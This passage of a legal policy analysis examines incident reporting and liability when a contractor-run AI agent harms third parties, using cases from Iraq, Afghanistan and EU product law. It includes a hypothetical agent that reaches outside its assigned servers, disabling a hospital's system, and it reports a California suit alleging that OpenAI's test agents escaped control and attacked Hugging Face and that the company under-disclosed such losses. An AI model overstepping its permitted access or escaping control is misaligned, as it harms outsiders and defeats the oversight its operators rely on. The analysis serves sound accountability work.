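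Victims are a good source of incident reports because they do not depend on the contractor for work. The guards in Al-Hillah hid the shooting, but the dead man's brothers complained. The Code of Federal Regulations requires procedures for receiving reports from other companies "or any other person", and California's emergency office must also accept reports from the public. Victims of AI agents may not realise that an agent was involved, a disadvantage that people in Iraq mostly did not have. The hospital's engineers would need the public contact point described earlier, and the agency would need to compare their complaints with the operator's reports, because complaints without matching reports would be more informative than the contractors' monthly summaries.

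A shared investigator could deal with the arguments that follow an incident. The companies would agree in advance to give their logs to one independent body, so that the hospital would not receive five conflicting accounts. Air accident investigation is a useful model. American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident out of civil trials, though courts can still hear the underlying facts. This makes it easier for companies to cooperate without hiding the evidence from victims. The investigator would need a right to the records, not just a promise of help. In a later audit of serious incidents in Iraq, SIGIR reported significant delays in getting information and access to military personnel from U.S. Central Command.

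An agency could begin by writing direct reporting, a public contact point and protection for prompt reports into its next contract. A shared investigator would take longer to set up and may be worth the cost only if many agencies use it.

### Too many reports

The oversight division in Baghdad had a serious argument for tracking only 43% of incidents. Its staff was small, and the military's definition of an incident covered any damage to equipment and any traffic accident. The division tracked eight of the 77 roadside and other improvised bombs in the cells' records, but a bomb that the enemy planted is little evidence of how a contractor behaved. The military told SIGIR that many incidents were not serious enough to deserve a commander's attention, and tracking more of them might well have left less time for the shootings.

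The problem was how the division chose which incidents to track. SIGIR found 122 untracked incidents that seemed to meet the division's own informal tests. When officials reviewed 41 of these that they had probably received and dismissed, they agreed that three should have been tracked. The July audit suggests a better approach, since the division tracked nearly every incident in the narrow category of weapons discharges. A clear definition that covers only as many incidents as the staff can handle is likely to work better than a broad one that officials quietly ignore.

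AI agents could produce far more reports than guards did. If thirty copies of the patching agent each attempt two forbidden commands a night, and the software blocks them, the operator would have 420 events to report each week. Nobody at the agency should have to read these one by one, so the operator's software can count them and send one weekly table, which would still show a sudden rise or a copy that kept trying to reach the same server.

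Telephone calls should be reserved for four events that a technician can recognise without legal advice: the agent has changed something on a system outside its list, an outsider says the agent harmed them, someone has tried and failed to stop the agent, or the logs are missing. The first would have applied to the hospital as soon as its server went down. If the same flaw appears at two hundred customers, the integrator can group the reports under one reference number but should record how many there are, because two hundred cases call for a faster repair than one. Someone outside the operator should review a sample of the events that did not lead to a call, as SIGIR did with the incidents the division had set aside.

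## Suing a company that worked for the government

Once the hospital knows which companies were behind the agent, it can sue them. The companies may argue that they were doing the government's work and should share some of its legal protection. The Supreme Court narrowed this defense in February and April 2026. In June it also eliminated the legal basis that foreign torture victims had used to sue American companies.

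The agency would be hard to sue. Nobody can claim damages from the United States unless Congress has consented. The Federal Tort Claims Act gives that consent for many wrongs by federal employees, but not for wrongs by contractors. It also has exceptions for officials' discretionary decisions and for the military's combatant activities in wartime. The agency's choice to let an AI agent patch its software was probably discretionary. The hospital will therefore do better to sue the contractors, which have two possible defenses.

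### Work that the government ordered

The older defense comes from *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940). A company built dikes to redirect the Missouri River, as its government contract specified. As expected, the river washed away almost 100 acres of the Yearsleys' farm. The Supreme Court held that the company was not liable, because the government had the power to authorize the work and the company had done only what the government authorized. A contractor must meet both conditions to use the defense.

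GEO Group, which runs an immigration detention centre in Colorado under a federal contract, argued for a stronger version of this defense. GEO made detainees clean the common areas without pay and punished those who refused with up to 72 hours in solitary confinement. It offered $1 a day for other jobs. Alejandro Menocal, a detainee there in 2014, sued on behalf of the detainees. GEO replied that its contract authorised both policies. The trial court found that nothing in the contract required GEO to adopt them, concluded that GEO had devised them itself, and said the case needed a trial.

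GEO appealed at once, arguing that it shared the government's immunity. An immunity is a right not to stand trial, so a defendant that loses on it can usually appeal before the trial begins, while one that loses on an ordinary defense has to wait until the case ends. The federal appeals courts had split 5-3 on whether the protection GEO claimed was an immunity or a defense, according to the Supreme Court's *The GEO Group, Inc. v. Menocal* (2025).

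On February 25, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against GEO without a dissent. Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that an immunity protects even a defendant that broke the law, whereas *Yearsley* protects a contractor only if it acted lawfully. *Yearsley* therefore provides a defense, not an immunity, and GEO must go through the trial court's proceedings before it can appeal. The federal government had sided with Menocal on this point.

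The ruling will save victims time. In the Abu Ghraib case against the contractor CACI, an early appeal over immunity and other defenses lasted from 2009 to 2012, when the appeals court decided it had no power to hear the appeal. A contractor that loses on *Yearsley* now has to hand over its contracts and logs and prepare for trial, which gives it more reason to settle. But a contractor with a clear written order can still win before trial, because the ruling affects only contractors whose defense the trial court rejects.

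### The helicopter hatch and the air conditioner

The other defense relies on preemption, the rule that state law gives way where it conflicts with federal law. American tort law is mostly state law, so a contractor that proves preemption defeats the claim. *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988) concerned a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash in training. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inward. The military's contract required it to open outward, and the manufacturer could not build a hatch that satisfied both. The Supreme Court held that federal law overrides state law in such a case if the supplier can show three things:

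- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment conformed to them;
- the supplier warned the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

Without the last condition, a supplier could keep quiet about a danger and then blame the government's design.

The opinion also gave an example in which the defense would fail. The government orders an air conditioner and specifies its cooling capacity, but not how to build it. If state law requires a safety feature, the manufacturer can include it and still deliver the promised cooling. The contract and state law do not conflict, so someone injured by the air conditioner can sue. The same is generally true if the government buys a stock model.

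### The bombing at Bagram

Ahmad Nayeb worked in a vehicle yard at Bagram Airfield, an American base in Afghanistan. A subcontractor of Fluor had hired him under "Afghan First", a policy that required contractors to employ as many Afghans as possible. The military had screened Nayeb, learned that he had once been involved with the Taliban, and approved him anyway. On Veterans Day 2016 he wore a suicide vest and walked towards a crowd at a running race. When Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old Army specialist, stopped him to ask questions, Nayeb detonated the vest. The explosion killed five people and wounded 17. Hencely suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries that permanently disabled him.

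The Army's investigation found Fluor primarily responsible. Base rules required the company to escort workers with Nayeb's type of badge everywhere except at their work site and to keep them in constant view. Fluor instead relied on a sign-out system that another Afghan employee ran, and on the day of the attack Nayeb went undetected for nearly an hour. Fluor's supervisors were unsure which of them was responsible for him. They had let him borrow tools his job did not require, which he used to build the bomb. They had not properly disciplined him for sleeping at work and leaving his work area, though Fluor could have dismissed him for either.

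Hencely sued Fluor in South Carolina, where two Fluor subsidiaries are located. Because a subcontractor had hired Nayeb, Fluor would not normally have been liable for his wrongs. But its Army contract made Fluor responsible for overseeing its subcontractors as well as its own staff, so Hencely could sue over Fluor's own failures: negligent supervision, negligent lending of tools, and keeping on a worker it should have dismissed.

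The lower courts threw the case out. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for South Carolina, Virginia and some neighbouring states, barred nearly all tort claims against contractors that worked under military command in combatant activities, even if the contractor had disobeyed the military. This rule came from *Saleh v. Titan* (2009), in which the D.C. Circuit rejected state-law claims by Abu Ghraib detainees.

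On April 22, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) that the suit could proceed. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, found no constitutional provision or statute that barred it. The wartime exception in the Federal Tort Claims Act protects the government, not its contractors. Even if the exception reflected a federal interest that could override state law, that interest would be in protecting the military's own decisions, and the military had told Fluor to watch Nayeb.

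Fluor could not rely on *Boyle* either. Thomas borrowed a comparison from Merrick Garland's dissent in *Saleh* and likened Fluor's contract to the one for the air conditioner. Fluor could have hired Afghans and run the base's logistics while also supervising Nayeb properly, so state law required nothing that the Army had forbidden. Hencely's claims could proceed because the government had "neither ordered nor authorized" the conduct he complained of.

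Fluor and the government also argued that the Constitution implicitly bars such suits by giving war powers to Congress and the President. In response, Thomas cited cases in which courts had made American officers pay for wartime wrongs, including a navy captain who seized a Danish ship in the 1790s on orders that exceeded the law. He also quoted the Defense Department, which had told contractors in 2008 that they were accountable under existing law for the negligence of their employees and subcontractors.

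### Justice Alito's dissent and the open questions

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, thought state law should not apply on a base in an active war zone. The military had accepted the risk of hiring a former Taliban member because it wanted to build up the Afghan economy and bring such men back into society. Fluor has said it will blame the military for the bombing. Alito expected its lawyers to question commanders about the hiring policy and demand sensitive documents, and he expected a jury to judge the policy. He also feared that contractors would begin to weigh each military order against what a jury might think of it years later.

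These predictions are realistic, since the military did know about Nayeb's past. But Hencely's claim is about escorts and tools, and the military's decisions would be on trial because of the defense Fluor has chosen. If a plan to blame the government were enough to bar a suit, any contractor in a war zone could block one by announcing such a plan.

Alito also pointed out that South Carolina law might unfairly require Fluor to pay all of Hencely's compensatory damages even if the military was partly at fault, because the military is immune. The majority did not resolve this.

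The Court left other questions open too. It assumed that Fluor had broken its instructions, but no jury has yet found the company negligent. Afghan law might govern the case, because South Carolina's courts usually apply the law of the place where the injury happened. Thomas called this academic, since both sides had relied on South Carolina law, while Alito thought it unsettled. The government had not ruled out invoking the state-secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The Court also did not say how specific an authorisation must be before a contractor's act counts as the government's own decision.

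Congress could answer some of these questions. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026) notes that the ruling also overturned the tests that the D.C. and Third Circuits used. The options it lists include restoring the protection by statute, as Congress once did for contractors that tested atomic weapons, and limiting it to contractors that followed specific government commands.

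### Al Shimari v. CACI

Three Iraqis formerly imprisoned at Abu Ghraib came much closer to being paid than Hencely has, but an appeals court struck down the verdict in their favor. They had sued CACI, the Virginia company that supplied interrogators to the prison. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *Following Radical Supreme Court Ruling, Appeals Court Strikes Down Historic Verdict Against* (2026) identifies them as Suhail Al Shimari, a school principal; Asa'ad Al-Zuba'e, a fruit vendor; and Salah Al-Ejaili, a journalist.

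According to the Fourth Circuit's March 2026 decision in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology*, CACI's interrogators at Abu Ghraib formally reported to military officers, but in practice there was a "command vacuum" in which CACI employees told military police how to treat detainees. The three plaintiffs suffered abuse that included sexual assault, forced nudity, attacks and threats with dogs, and long periods in painful positions. They alleged that the interrogators had conspired with the military police to "soften up" prisoners for questioning, not that CACI's staff had abused them directly. CACI's headquarters received reports of abuse in October 2003 and did nothing to stop it.

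Al Shimari filed the suit in June 2008. It survived more than twenty motions to dismiss and went to the appeals court six times. A first jury deadlocked in April 2024, and in November a second jury awarded each of the three plaintiffs $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, $42 million in all. It was the only case brought by Abu Ghraib detainees to reach trial. Of the others, one was dismissed in 2009 and another was settled in 2012, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Victory for Abu Ghraib Torture Survivors*.

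On March 12, 2026, the Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict by two votes to one. CACI had claimed a share of the government's immunity. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case* explains that this defence failed because CACI never argued that the government had authorised the specific acts. CACI had reason not to argue this, because it would have had to say that officials ordered the abuse, and the same court had ruled in 2016 that the military cannot lawfully direct a contractor to do something illegal.

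The men had won under the Alien Tort Statute. This 1789 law gives federal courts the power to hear foreigners' claims over wrongs "committed in violation of the law of nations", but it does not itself create a right to sue. In 2004 the Supreme Court had let judges recognise a few modern claims if the international rule behind them was as widely accepted and clearly defined as those of the eighteenth century, and torture seemed to meet that test.

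On June 23, 2026, the Supreme Court ended this practice in *Cisco Systems v. Doe*, a suit accusing Cisco of aiding torture in China. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) explains that courts may not create new claims for violations of international norms, because that is Congress's job. The justices left in place only claims for the three offences that lawyers recognised in 1789: violating a safe conduct, infringing the rights of ambassadors, and piracy.

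The Center for Constitutional Rights (2026), which represents the three Iraqis, filed a brief in July on how *Cisco* affected their case. It argued that CACI's conduct was comparable to piracy because the company had acted cruelly, for profit, without a government's authority and beyond the reach of any foreign state. The Fourth Circuit had called the defendants "modern-day pirates" in its March decision, but the same three judges withdrew it on August 28. Their opinion on rehearing, *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* (2026), ordered the case dismissed in a few paragraphs. Judge Marvin Quattlebaum added that piracy means robbery at sea, that the men had never claimed piracy, and that if their comparison worked, any modern human rights violation would count.

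### What happened to the Iraqis' state-law claims

The Iraqis' suit originally included eleven claims under ordinary tort law, the kind of law Hencely used. *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology, Inc.* (2018), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, recounts how they lost those claims.

Al-Zuba'e, Al-Ejaili and a fourth man, Taha Rashid, joined the suit in September 2008, after the normal deadline. The judge at first accepted their tort claims because an earlier class action had paused the time limit, but he dismissed those claims in March 2013 after a new ruling from the Virginia Supreme Court. Al Shimari had sued earlier, so his tort claims survived until June 2013, when the judge held that Iraqi law governed them and did not allow CACI to be held liable. The Fourth Circuit set that judgment aside in 2014. But in January 2017 the plaintiffs dropped every remaining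 tort claim "with prejudice", so they can never bring those claims again.

The men probably dropped the tort claims because they looked hopeless by then. The Fourth Circuit had adopted the *Saleh* rule in 2014, so CACI could argue that federal law overrode those claims, and the problem of Iraqi law remained. The men kept their claims under the Alien Tort Statute, which were federal, and the Fourth Circuit later confirmed that the *Saleh* rule did not affect them. Dropping the weaker claims was reasonable, but it turned out badly. *Hencely* removed the federal-law obstacle to the tort claims in April 2026, and *Cisco* ended the Alien Tort Statute claims two months later.

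The two rulings are more consistent than their results suggest, because in both the Supreme Court refused to let judges make federal law that Congress had not enacted. Hencely already had a state-law claim, which a judge-made rule had blocked, whereas the Iraqis needed judges to create their claim. The same principle therefore helps a victim with an ordinary negligence case but hurts one who depends on international law.

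Foreign victims can still sue under state tort law, and the plaintiffs in *Cisco* are now arguing that the Alien Tort Statute at least lets a federal court hear such claims. If the patching agent disabled a hospital in Jordan, the hospital should bring a negligence claim from the start, file it within the shortest time limit that might apply, and find out early whether the court would use Jordanian law. The August dismissal was "without prejudice", so the three Iraqis could in theory file a new case, but after more than twenty years the time limits have probably run out.

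### What the agency wrote

None of these cases involved an AI agent, so applying them to the hospital example is analysis rather than settled law. The outcome would depend heavily on the agency's written instructions.

| What the agency wrote | Closest case | Who probably benefits |
|---|---|---|
| "Find and patch the flaws in our software" | The air conditioner | Hospital |
| "Work only on these 40 servers" | Fluor's duty to escort Nayeb | Hospital |
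| "The agent must never wait for human approval" | The helicopter hatch | Contractor, if waiting would have prevented the harm and it gave the necessary warnings |
| "Change any system you need to" | *Yearsley*, with doubtful authority | Hospital, but less certainly |
| "Disable the server at this address" | *Yearsley* | Contractor, if the order was lawful |

An agency that asks only for patched software is like the buyer of the air conditioner. The prime contractor could have patched every server on time and also confined the agent to its assigned systems, so state negligence law would not have required anything the contract prohibited.

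The contractor could reasonably reply that the agency knew an agent picks its own methods, and arguably paid for that freedom, whereas the buyer of an air conditioner does not expect it to choose how to cool the room. GEO's case suggests this argument might fail, because the trial court treated the work rules as GEO's own even though its contract left it room to run the detention centre. An agency that leaves a choice to a contractor has not made that choice itself. The Supreme Court asked in *Hencely* whether the act could reasonably be considered the military's own decision, and nobody at the agency decided to disable a hospital's bookings.

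Still, if the agency had given no instructions about method, the hospital would be in a weaker position than Hencely, because the Army had told Fluor to escort Nayeb and Fluor did not dispute that officials had found it in breach. The air conditioner example was only an illustration in an opinion about a helicopter. The hospital would have a much stronger case if the agency had listed the permitted servers, because the contractor would then have done what the agency had forbidden. The hospital cannot enforce the contract, but it can use the breach as evidence that the agency never authorised the intrusion.

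The integrator could invoke the *Boyle* defense by arguing that it supplied a product whose design the agency had approved. If it sold the same agent to two hundred customers, the agent looks like a stock model, for which the defense generally fails. If the agency approved a special design, the integrator would have to show that the approved specifications covered the account that reached outside the assigned systems. It would also have to show that it had told the agency about any danger that it knew of and the agency did not, so the defense would fail if the integrator knew how far the account reached and said nothing.

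An agent's unpredictability both helps and hurts the hospital's case. The less anyone expected the agent's route into the booking server, the harder it is for the contractor to argue that the government chose it, but the easier it is to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

### A broad authorisation

A contractor would prefer a sentence such as "the contractor may change any system it considers necessary to secure the agency's network". If the booking server was connected to that network, the contractor could argue that it stayed within its authority, one of the two conditions in *Yearsley*.

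The other condition is harder to meet, because the agency must itself have had the power it gave the contractor. The government could lawfully flood the Yearsleys' land, but a civilian agency that buys patches has no general right to enter a private hospital's computers. The anti-hacking law's exemption for law enforcement and intelligence work would hardly cover routine maintenance. A court might also read "any system" to mean any of the agency's own systems, since the agency could not properly offer any others. The contractor could therefore argue that the broad wording protects it, but that argument would probably fail.

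The new program that lets vetted companies act against foreign criminals online is a harder case, because the government may have the power to authorize what the company did. Suppose again that a gang has hijacked the hospital's server, and a company in the program disables it. If the program's two directors lawfully ordered the company to disable the server at that address, *Yearsley* would protect it. If they approved only a list of the gang's servers abroad, the company went beyond its authority. An order to disable "the gang's infrastructure, wherever located" is less clear, because it arguably includes a server that the gang controls but the hospital owns. The company's lawyers would want that wording, but the directors should refuse to sign it.

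The hospital might not learn which wording the directors had used. The government could invoke the state-secrets privilege over the order, and without the order neither side could easily prove what it allowed. CACI's trial went ahead without revealing any secrets, but by then the Army had published detailed reports on Abu Ghraib. A month-old operation against a gang that is still active would be far more sensitive.

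If *Yearsley* did protect the company, the hospital could be left with nobody to sue. The directors' choice of target would probably count as a discretionary decision, for which the government has kept its immunity. Criminal charges against the people involved would not cover the hospital's losses, so it would need a compensation fund or an act of Congress.

Close supervision creates a similar difficulty. The contractor can use each approval from the agency's duty officer as evidence that the government authorised the action. If a tired officer approved a request to restart a server that turned out to be the hospital's, the operator would claim to have followed orders. Approval is still worth requiring for risky actions, because preventing harm is better than suing over it. The contract can reduce the problem by stating that no approval covers a system the agency does not own, and that an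 approval is valid only if the request correctly named the system's owner.

Hencely also had an Army investigation that detailed which duties Fluor had failed to perform. An agency that doesn't want to draw attention to its own part in an accident may never write such a report. The hospital's best evidence would then be the signed grants of authority.

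## Dividing the loss among developer, integrator and operator

If the defenses for government work fail and the hospital proves its $10 million loss, a court must decide which companies owe the money. In this example, the operator did not monitor the agent, the integrator gave it an account with too much access, and the developer's model did not follow the limits in its instructions. The operator is the most at fault, but the hospital can collect only from companies that have the money, and the operator is the least able to pay.

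### When the hirer pays for a contractor's negligence

The prime contractor does not ordinarily have to pay for the operator's negligence, because the operator is an independent contractor. The usual justification for this rule is that a contractor is better able than its hirer to prevent accidents and can include the cost of insurance in its price. The rule works well as long as the contractor can pay. When it can't, the victim's best hope is one of the exceptions to the rule.

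A hirer is liable for its own carelessness in choosing a contractor. If the prime contractor never asked whether the operator had run an agent before, the hospital could argue that a basic check would have ruled the operator out. But most courts don't treat a lack of money or insurance as incompetence, so a prime contractor that picked a skilled operator who couldn't pay for the loss has probably not been negligent.

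A hirer that keeps control over part of the work must use that control with reasonable care. A general right to inspect or stop the work does not usually make the hirer liable, but directing how the contractor does the job can. A prime contractor that approves each night's list of patches therefore takes on more legal risk than one that never reviews it. Unfortunately, this discourages the oversight that clients want from their prime contractors.

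Some work is so dangerous that the hirer stays liable even if it chose its contractor carefully. In *Majestic Realty v. Toti* (1959), a parking authority in Paterson, New Jersey, hired a company to demolish buildings, and the wrecking ball knocked part of a wall onto the roof next door. The state's supreme court held that the authority could be liable because demolition in a busy part of a city is inherently dangerous. Courts keep this category small. Patching software would probably fall outside it, but work done by an agent built to break into other people's systems would be more likely to qualify.

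The New Jersey court also noted that the authority had chosen the demolition company, while the neighbour had no say. It saw considerable merit in making the hirer pay when a contractor can't. American courts have generally not adopted that rule, but the reasoning also applies to the hospital.

Finally, the law does not let people delegate certain duties. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), the California Supreme Court held a driver liable for a crash after a mechanic had repaired her brakes badly, because keeping the brakes in order remained her duty. Statutes and safety regulations create many of these duties. None clearly requires a company to keep its AI agent out of strangers' computers regardless of who runs it, though a one-sentence statute could create that duty.

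### Is the agent a product, an employee or a contractor?

These rules cover the people and companies around the agent. Courts also need a way to treat the agent's own conduct, and each of the obvious analogies would make a different company liable.

| If the law treats the agent as | Operator | Integrator | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A product | Liable if it used the agent carelessly | Liable for defects in the finished agent | Liable for a defective model, as the maker of a component |
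| The operator's employee | Liable for the agent's wrongs in the course of its work, even if careful | Liable only for its own negligence | Liable only for its own negligence |
| An independent contractor | Usually not liable for the agent's wrongs | Liable only for its own negligence | Liable only for its own negligence |

The contractor comparison is the worst of the three. An agent has no money, so any loss the law assigned to it would stay with the hospital. The comparison would also reward a company for giving its agent more freedom, because a person is a contractor when they choose how to do the work.

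In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), one of the cases that Blycha and colleagues cite on responsibility for automated systems, Air Canada similarly argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that a passenger could claim a bereavement discount after flying. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The claim was small and the decision binds no other court, but a larger company with a more capable agent would find it just as hard to make the argument sound reasonable.

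Treating the agent as an employee avoids this problem. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024) that a company should not owe less care because it has replaced a person with a program. A program has no intentions for a court to examine, so Ayres and Balkin would judge its conduct by objective standards, such as what a reasonable person would have done. The hospital would then not need to find the technician who made the mistake. But the agent's employer would bear the loss, and in the hospital example that is most likely the operator, which can't pay.

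A court might treat a software supplier as an agent of the employer that uses its software. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man rejected for more than 100 jobs sued Workday, whose software had screened his applications. Judge Rita Lin let the claim proceed in July 2024. She reasoned that employers had allegedly delegated the job of rejecting applicants to Workday, which could make it their agent under anti-discrimination law. The ruling concerned particular statutes and did not find Workday liable, but plaintiffs could use similar reasoning against an integrator whose customers have delegated a decision to it.

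Treating an AI agent as a product extends liability furthest up the chain. American courts long hesitated to call software a product, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character Technologies over the death of a teenager who had used its chatbot. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design. She also let the family proceed against Google as the alleged maker of a component. The parties later settled, so no court decided whether the component was defective.

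In the hospital's case, the defect would be an account that worked outside the assigned systems. Many American courts ask whether a safer design was practical, and here it plainly was. But product liability, like negligence, often excludes purely financial loss.

A court can treat an AI agent as both a product and a tool, so it may have to divide the loss. A Florida jury divided fault for a car crash in August 2025. A driver using Tesla's Autopilot had looked down for a dropped phone and killed a woman beside the road. The car was a product in the claim against Tesla, but it was also a tool the driver was using. The jury put 67% of the fault on the driver and 33% on Tesla. Tesla owed roughly $43 million of the approximately $129 million in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages, and said it would appeal.

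### The European Union's new product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), defines software as a product. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026, and makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were careful. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or the law requires. In deciding this, a court must consider the product's ability to keep learning after release.

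In the hospital example, the integrator would be the manufacturer of the agent. The developer would be the manufacturer of a component, the model, and would also be liable if a defect in the model made the agent defective. If the developer is outside the EU, the victim can also pursue the importer or the developer's authorised representative. The prime contractor would count as a manufacturer if it sold the agent under its own name or built one for its own use. The operator would normally be only a user, so a victim would have to sue it under ordinary national law.

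An operator becomes a manufacturer itself if it substantially modifies the agent outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. Where safety rules set no threshold for substantial modification, a change qualifies if it altered the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment had not foreseen, and also created a new risk or increased an existing one. Connecting a patching agent to a hospital's network might qualify. The operator could still avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part it had not modified.

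Manufacturers can usually defend themselves by showing that the defect probably arose after they released the product. The directive removes this defence when the defect results from a software update, or the lack of a safety update, within the manufacturer's control. This matters a great deal for developers that host their own models and change them every month.

A victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but gets considerable help. Once the claim looks plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes a defect in any of these cases:

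- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage;
- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use.

If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the victim shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court also presumes it. Defendants can rebut all these presumptions. An agent that leaves its assigned servers and shuts down a stranger's machine looks like an obvious malfunction, so the integrator would probably have to explain it.

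Under the directive, companies liable for the same damage can each be liable for all of it, and the one that pays can seek contributions from the others. An operator's carelessness does not reduce what the integrator owes the victim, and no contract can limit the victim's claim. When a victim cannot identify a liable company in the EU, a distributor has one month to name one, or to name its own supplier, before it becomes liable itself. A distributor with a register of the companies in the supply chain could do this the same day.

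However, only a natural person can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, or damage to property or data that is not used purely for work. The hospital's $10 million would not qualify. A patient who became seriously ill because the booking failure delayed an operation could sue, and a health insurer that had paid for the patient's treatment could take over the claim. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) also distinguishes harm to people from lost money, and reports that JPMorgan leaves the client to bear losses caused by its AI agent. The directive's ban on limiting liability by contract does not affect that term, because the directive does not cover a client's lost money.

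A second European proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped the hospital. It would have made fault and causation easier to prove in ordinary negligence claims, including claims by organisations, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed the Italian MEP Brando Benifei about the gaps this left and the case for a new attempt. The parties that usually support the Commission's president disagree about bringing such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

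### How far member states have adopted it

A directive takes effect through national laws, and many governments will miss the December 9, 2026 deadline for passing them. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress, including Spain and Portugal.

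Germany has since caught up by modernizing its product liability law. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) announced a Bundestag vote for October 8, and a press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), confirmed that week that the law had passed. From December 9, German manufacturers will be liable for apps and AI systems too (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria is further behind. Its draft was open for comment until November 12, and the government had still not sent a bill to parliament on December 4 (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Januschewsky, who was about to release an app built with an AI coding tool, thinks the new rules matter more to small software businesses than the AI Act does.

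The delay affects victims because a directive that a country has not adopted cannot by itself impose duties on a private company. An Austrian patient would have to rely on the old law, which judges must read in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows, or sue the Austrian state for failing to adopt the directive.

National laws will also differ, even though the directive mostly forbids stricter or looser rules. The directive lets a manufacturer escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but countries may depart from that defence in some cases. Reed Smith reports that Finland will keep excluding the defence, while Germany retains it. AI developers will want to use it often, since they can rarely predict everything a model will do. Finland and Sweden have also proposed a lower threshold for the presumption in technically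 complex cases, which the EU's Court of Justice may have to review.

### California's case against OpenAI

The largest American case about an AI agent's conduct will not compensate anyone in the hospital's position. On November 16, 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights that the whole community shares.

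In its complaint, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known types of weaknesses and too little oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped, learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, and obstructed the state's investigation. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had disclosed only 27 publicly.

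OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state was singling out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards, Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Saying that every major lab has identified the problem could hurt OpenAI in court, because it is hard to call such a problem unforeseeable. In early December the case was still at its first stage, and no judge had tested any of the allegations.

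The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The state may instead try to count each misleading statement to a customer, which could make the total far larger. The penalties would go to the public, and Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim to recover its losses.

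OpenAI trained the models and ran the agents, so the court won't have to divide fault between a developer and an operator. It may still have to decide how much care a developer owes to strangers when it knows its model is unpredictable. A finding that the attack was foreseeable would help the hospital's case against both the developer and the other companies. Blycha and colleagues argue that a company deploying an agent ought to know about such harm from published incidents. After the Hugging Face incident, an integrator could hardly claim it never imagined an agent leaving its assigned systems.

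The nuisance claim could have wider effects. California courts made three companies jointly liable for the cost of removing lead paint from homes, decades after they had sold it, because they had promoted it for indoor use knowing the danger. The companies had no control over the painters. A similar ruling against OpenAI would suggest that distance from the accident is a weak defence for a developer that knew the risk and encouraged the use. But a trial court's decision wouldn't bind other courts, and a settlement might leave the legal question open.

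### Who pays when the operator cannot?

Suppose a court assigns 50% of the fault for a $10 million loss to the operator, 30% to the integrator and 20% to the developer. Their shares are $5 million, $3 million and $2 million, but the operator has only $1 million. Who bears the $4 million the operator can't pay depends on which of two rules applies, and American states differ on this.

Under several liability, each company pays only its own share. The hospital collects $1 million from the operator, $3 million from the integrator and $2 million from the developer, and loses the other $4 million. Under joint and several liability, each company is liable for the whole loss, and the hospital gets its full $10 million. If a court divides the operator's unpaid $4 million between the other two in proportion to their fault, three to two, the integrator pays another $2.4 million, for a total of $5.4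 million, and the developer pays another $1.6 million, for a total of $3.6 million. The hospital could also collect all $9 million that the operator doesn't pay from the developer, which would then have to recover the integrator's part.

Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its share, which is why Tesla owed a third of the compensation. California makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses such as the hospital's, though not for pain and suffering. The hospital could therefore gain or lose $4 million depending on which state's law applied.

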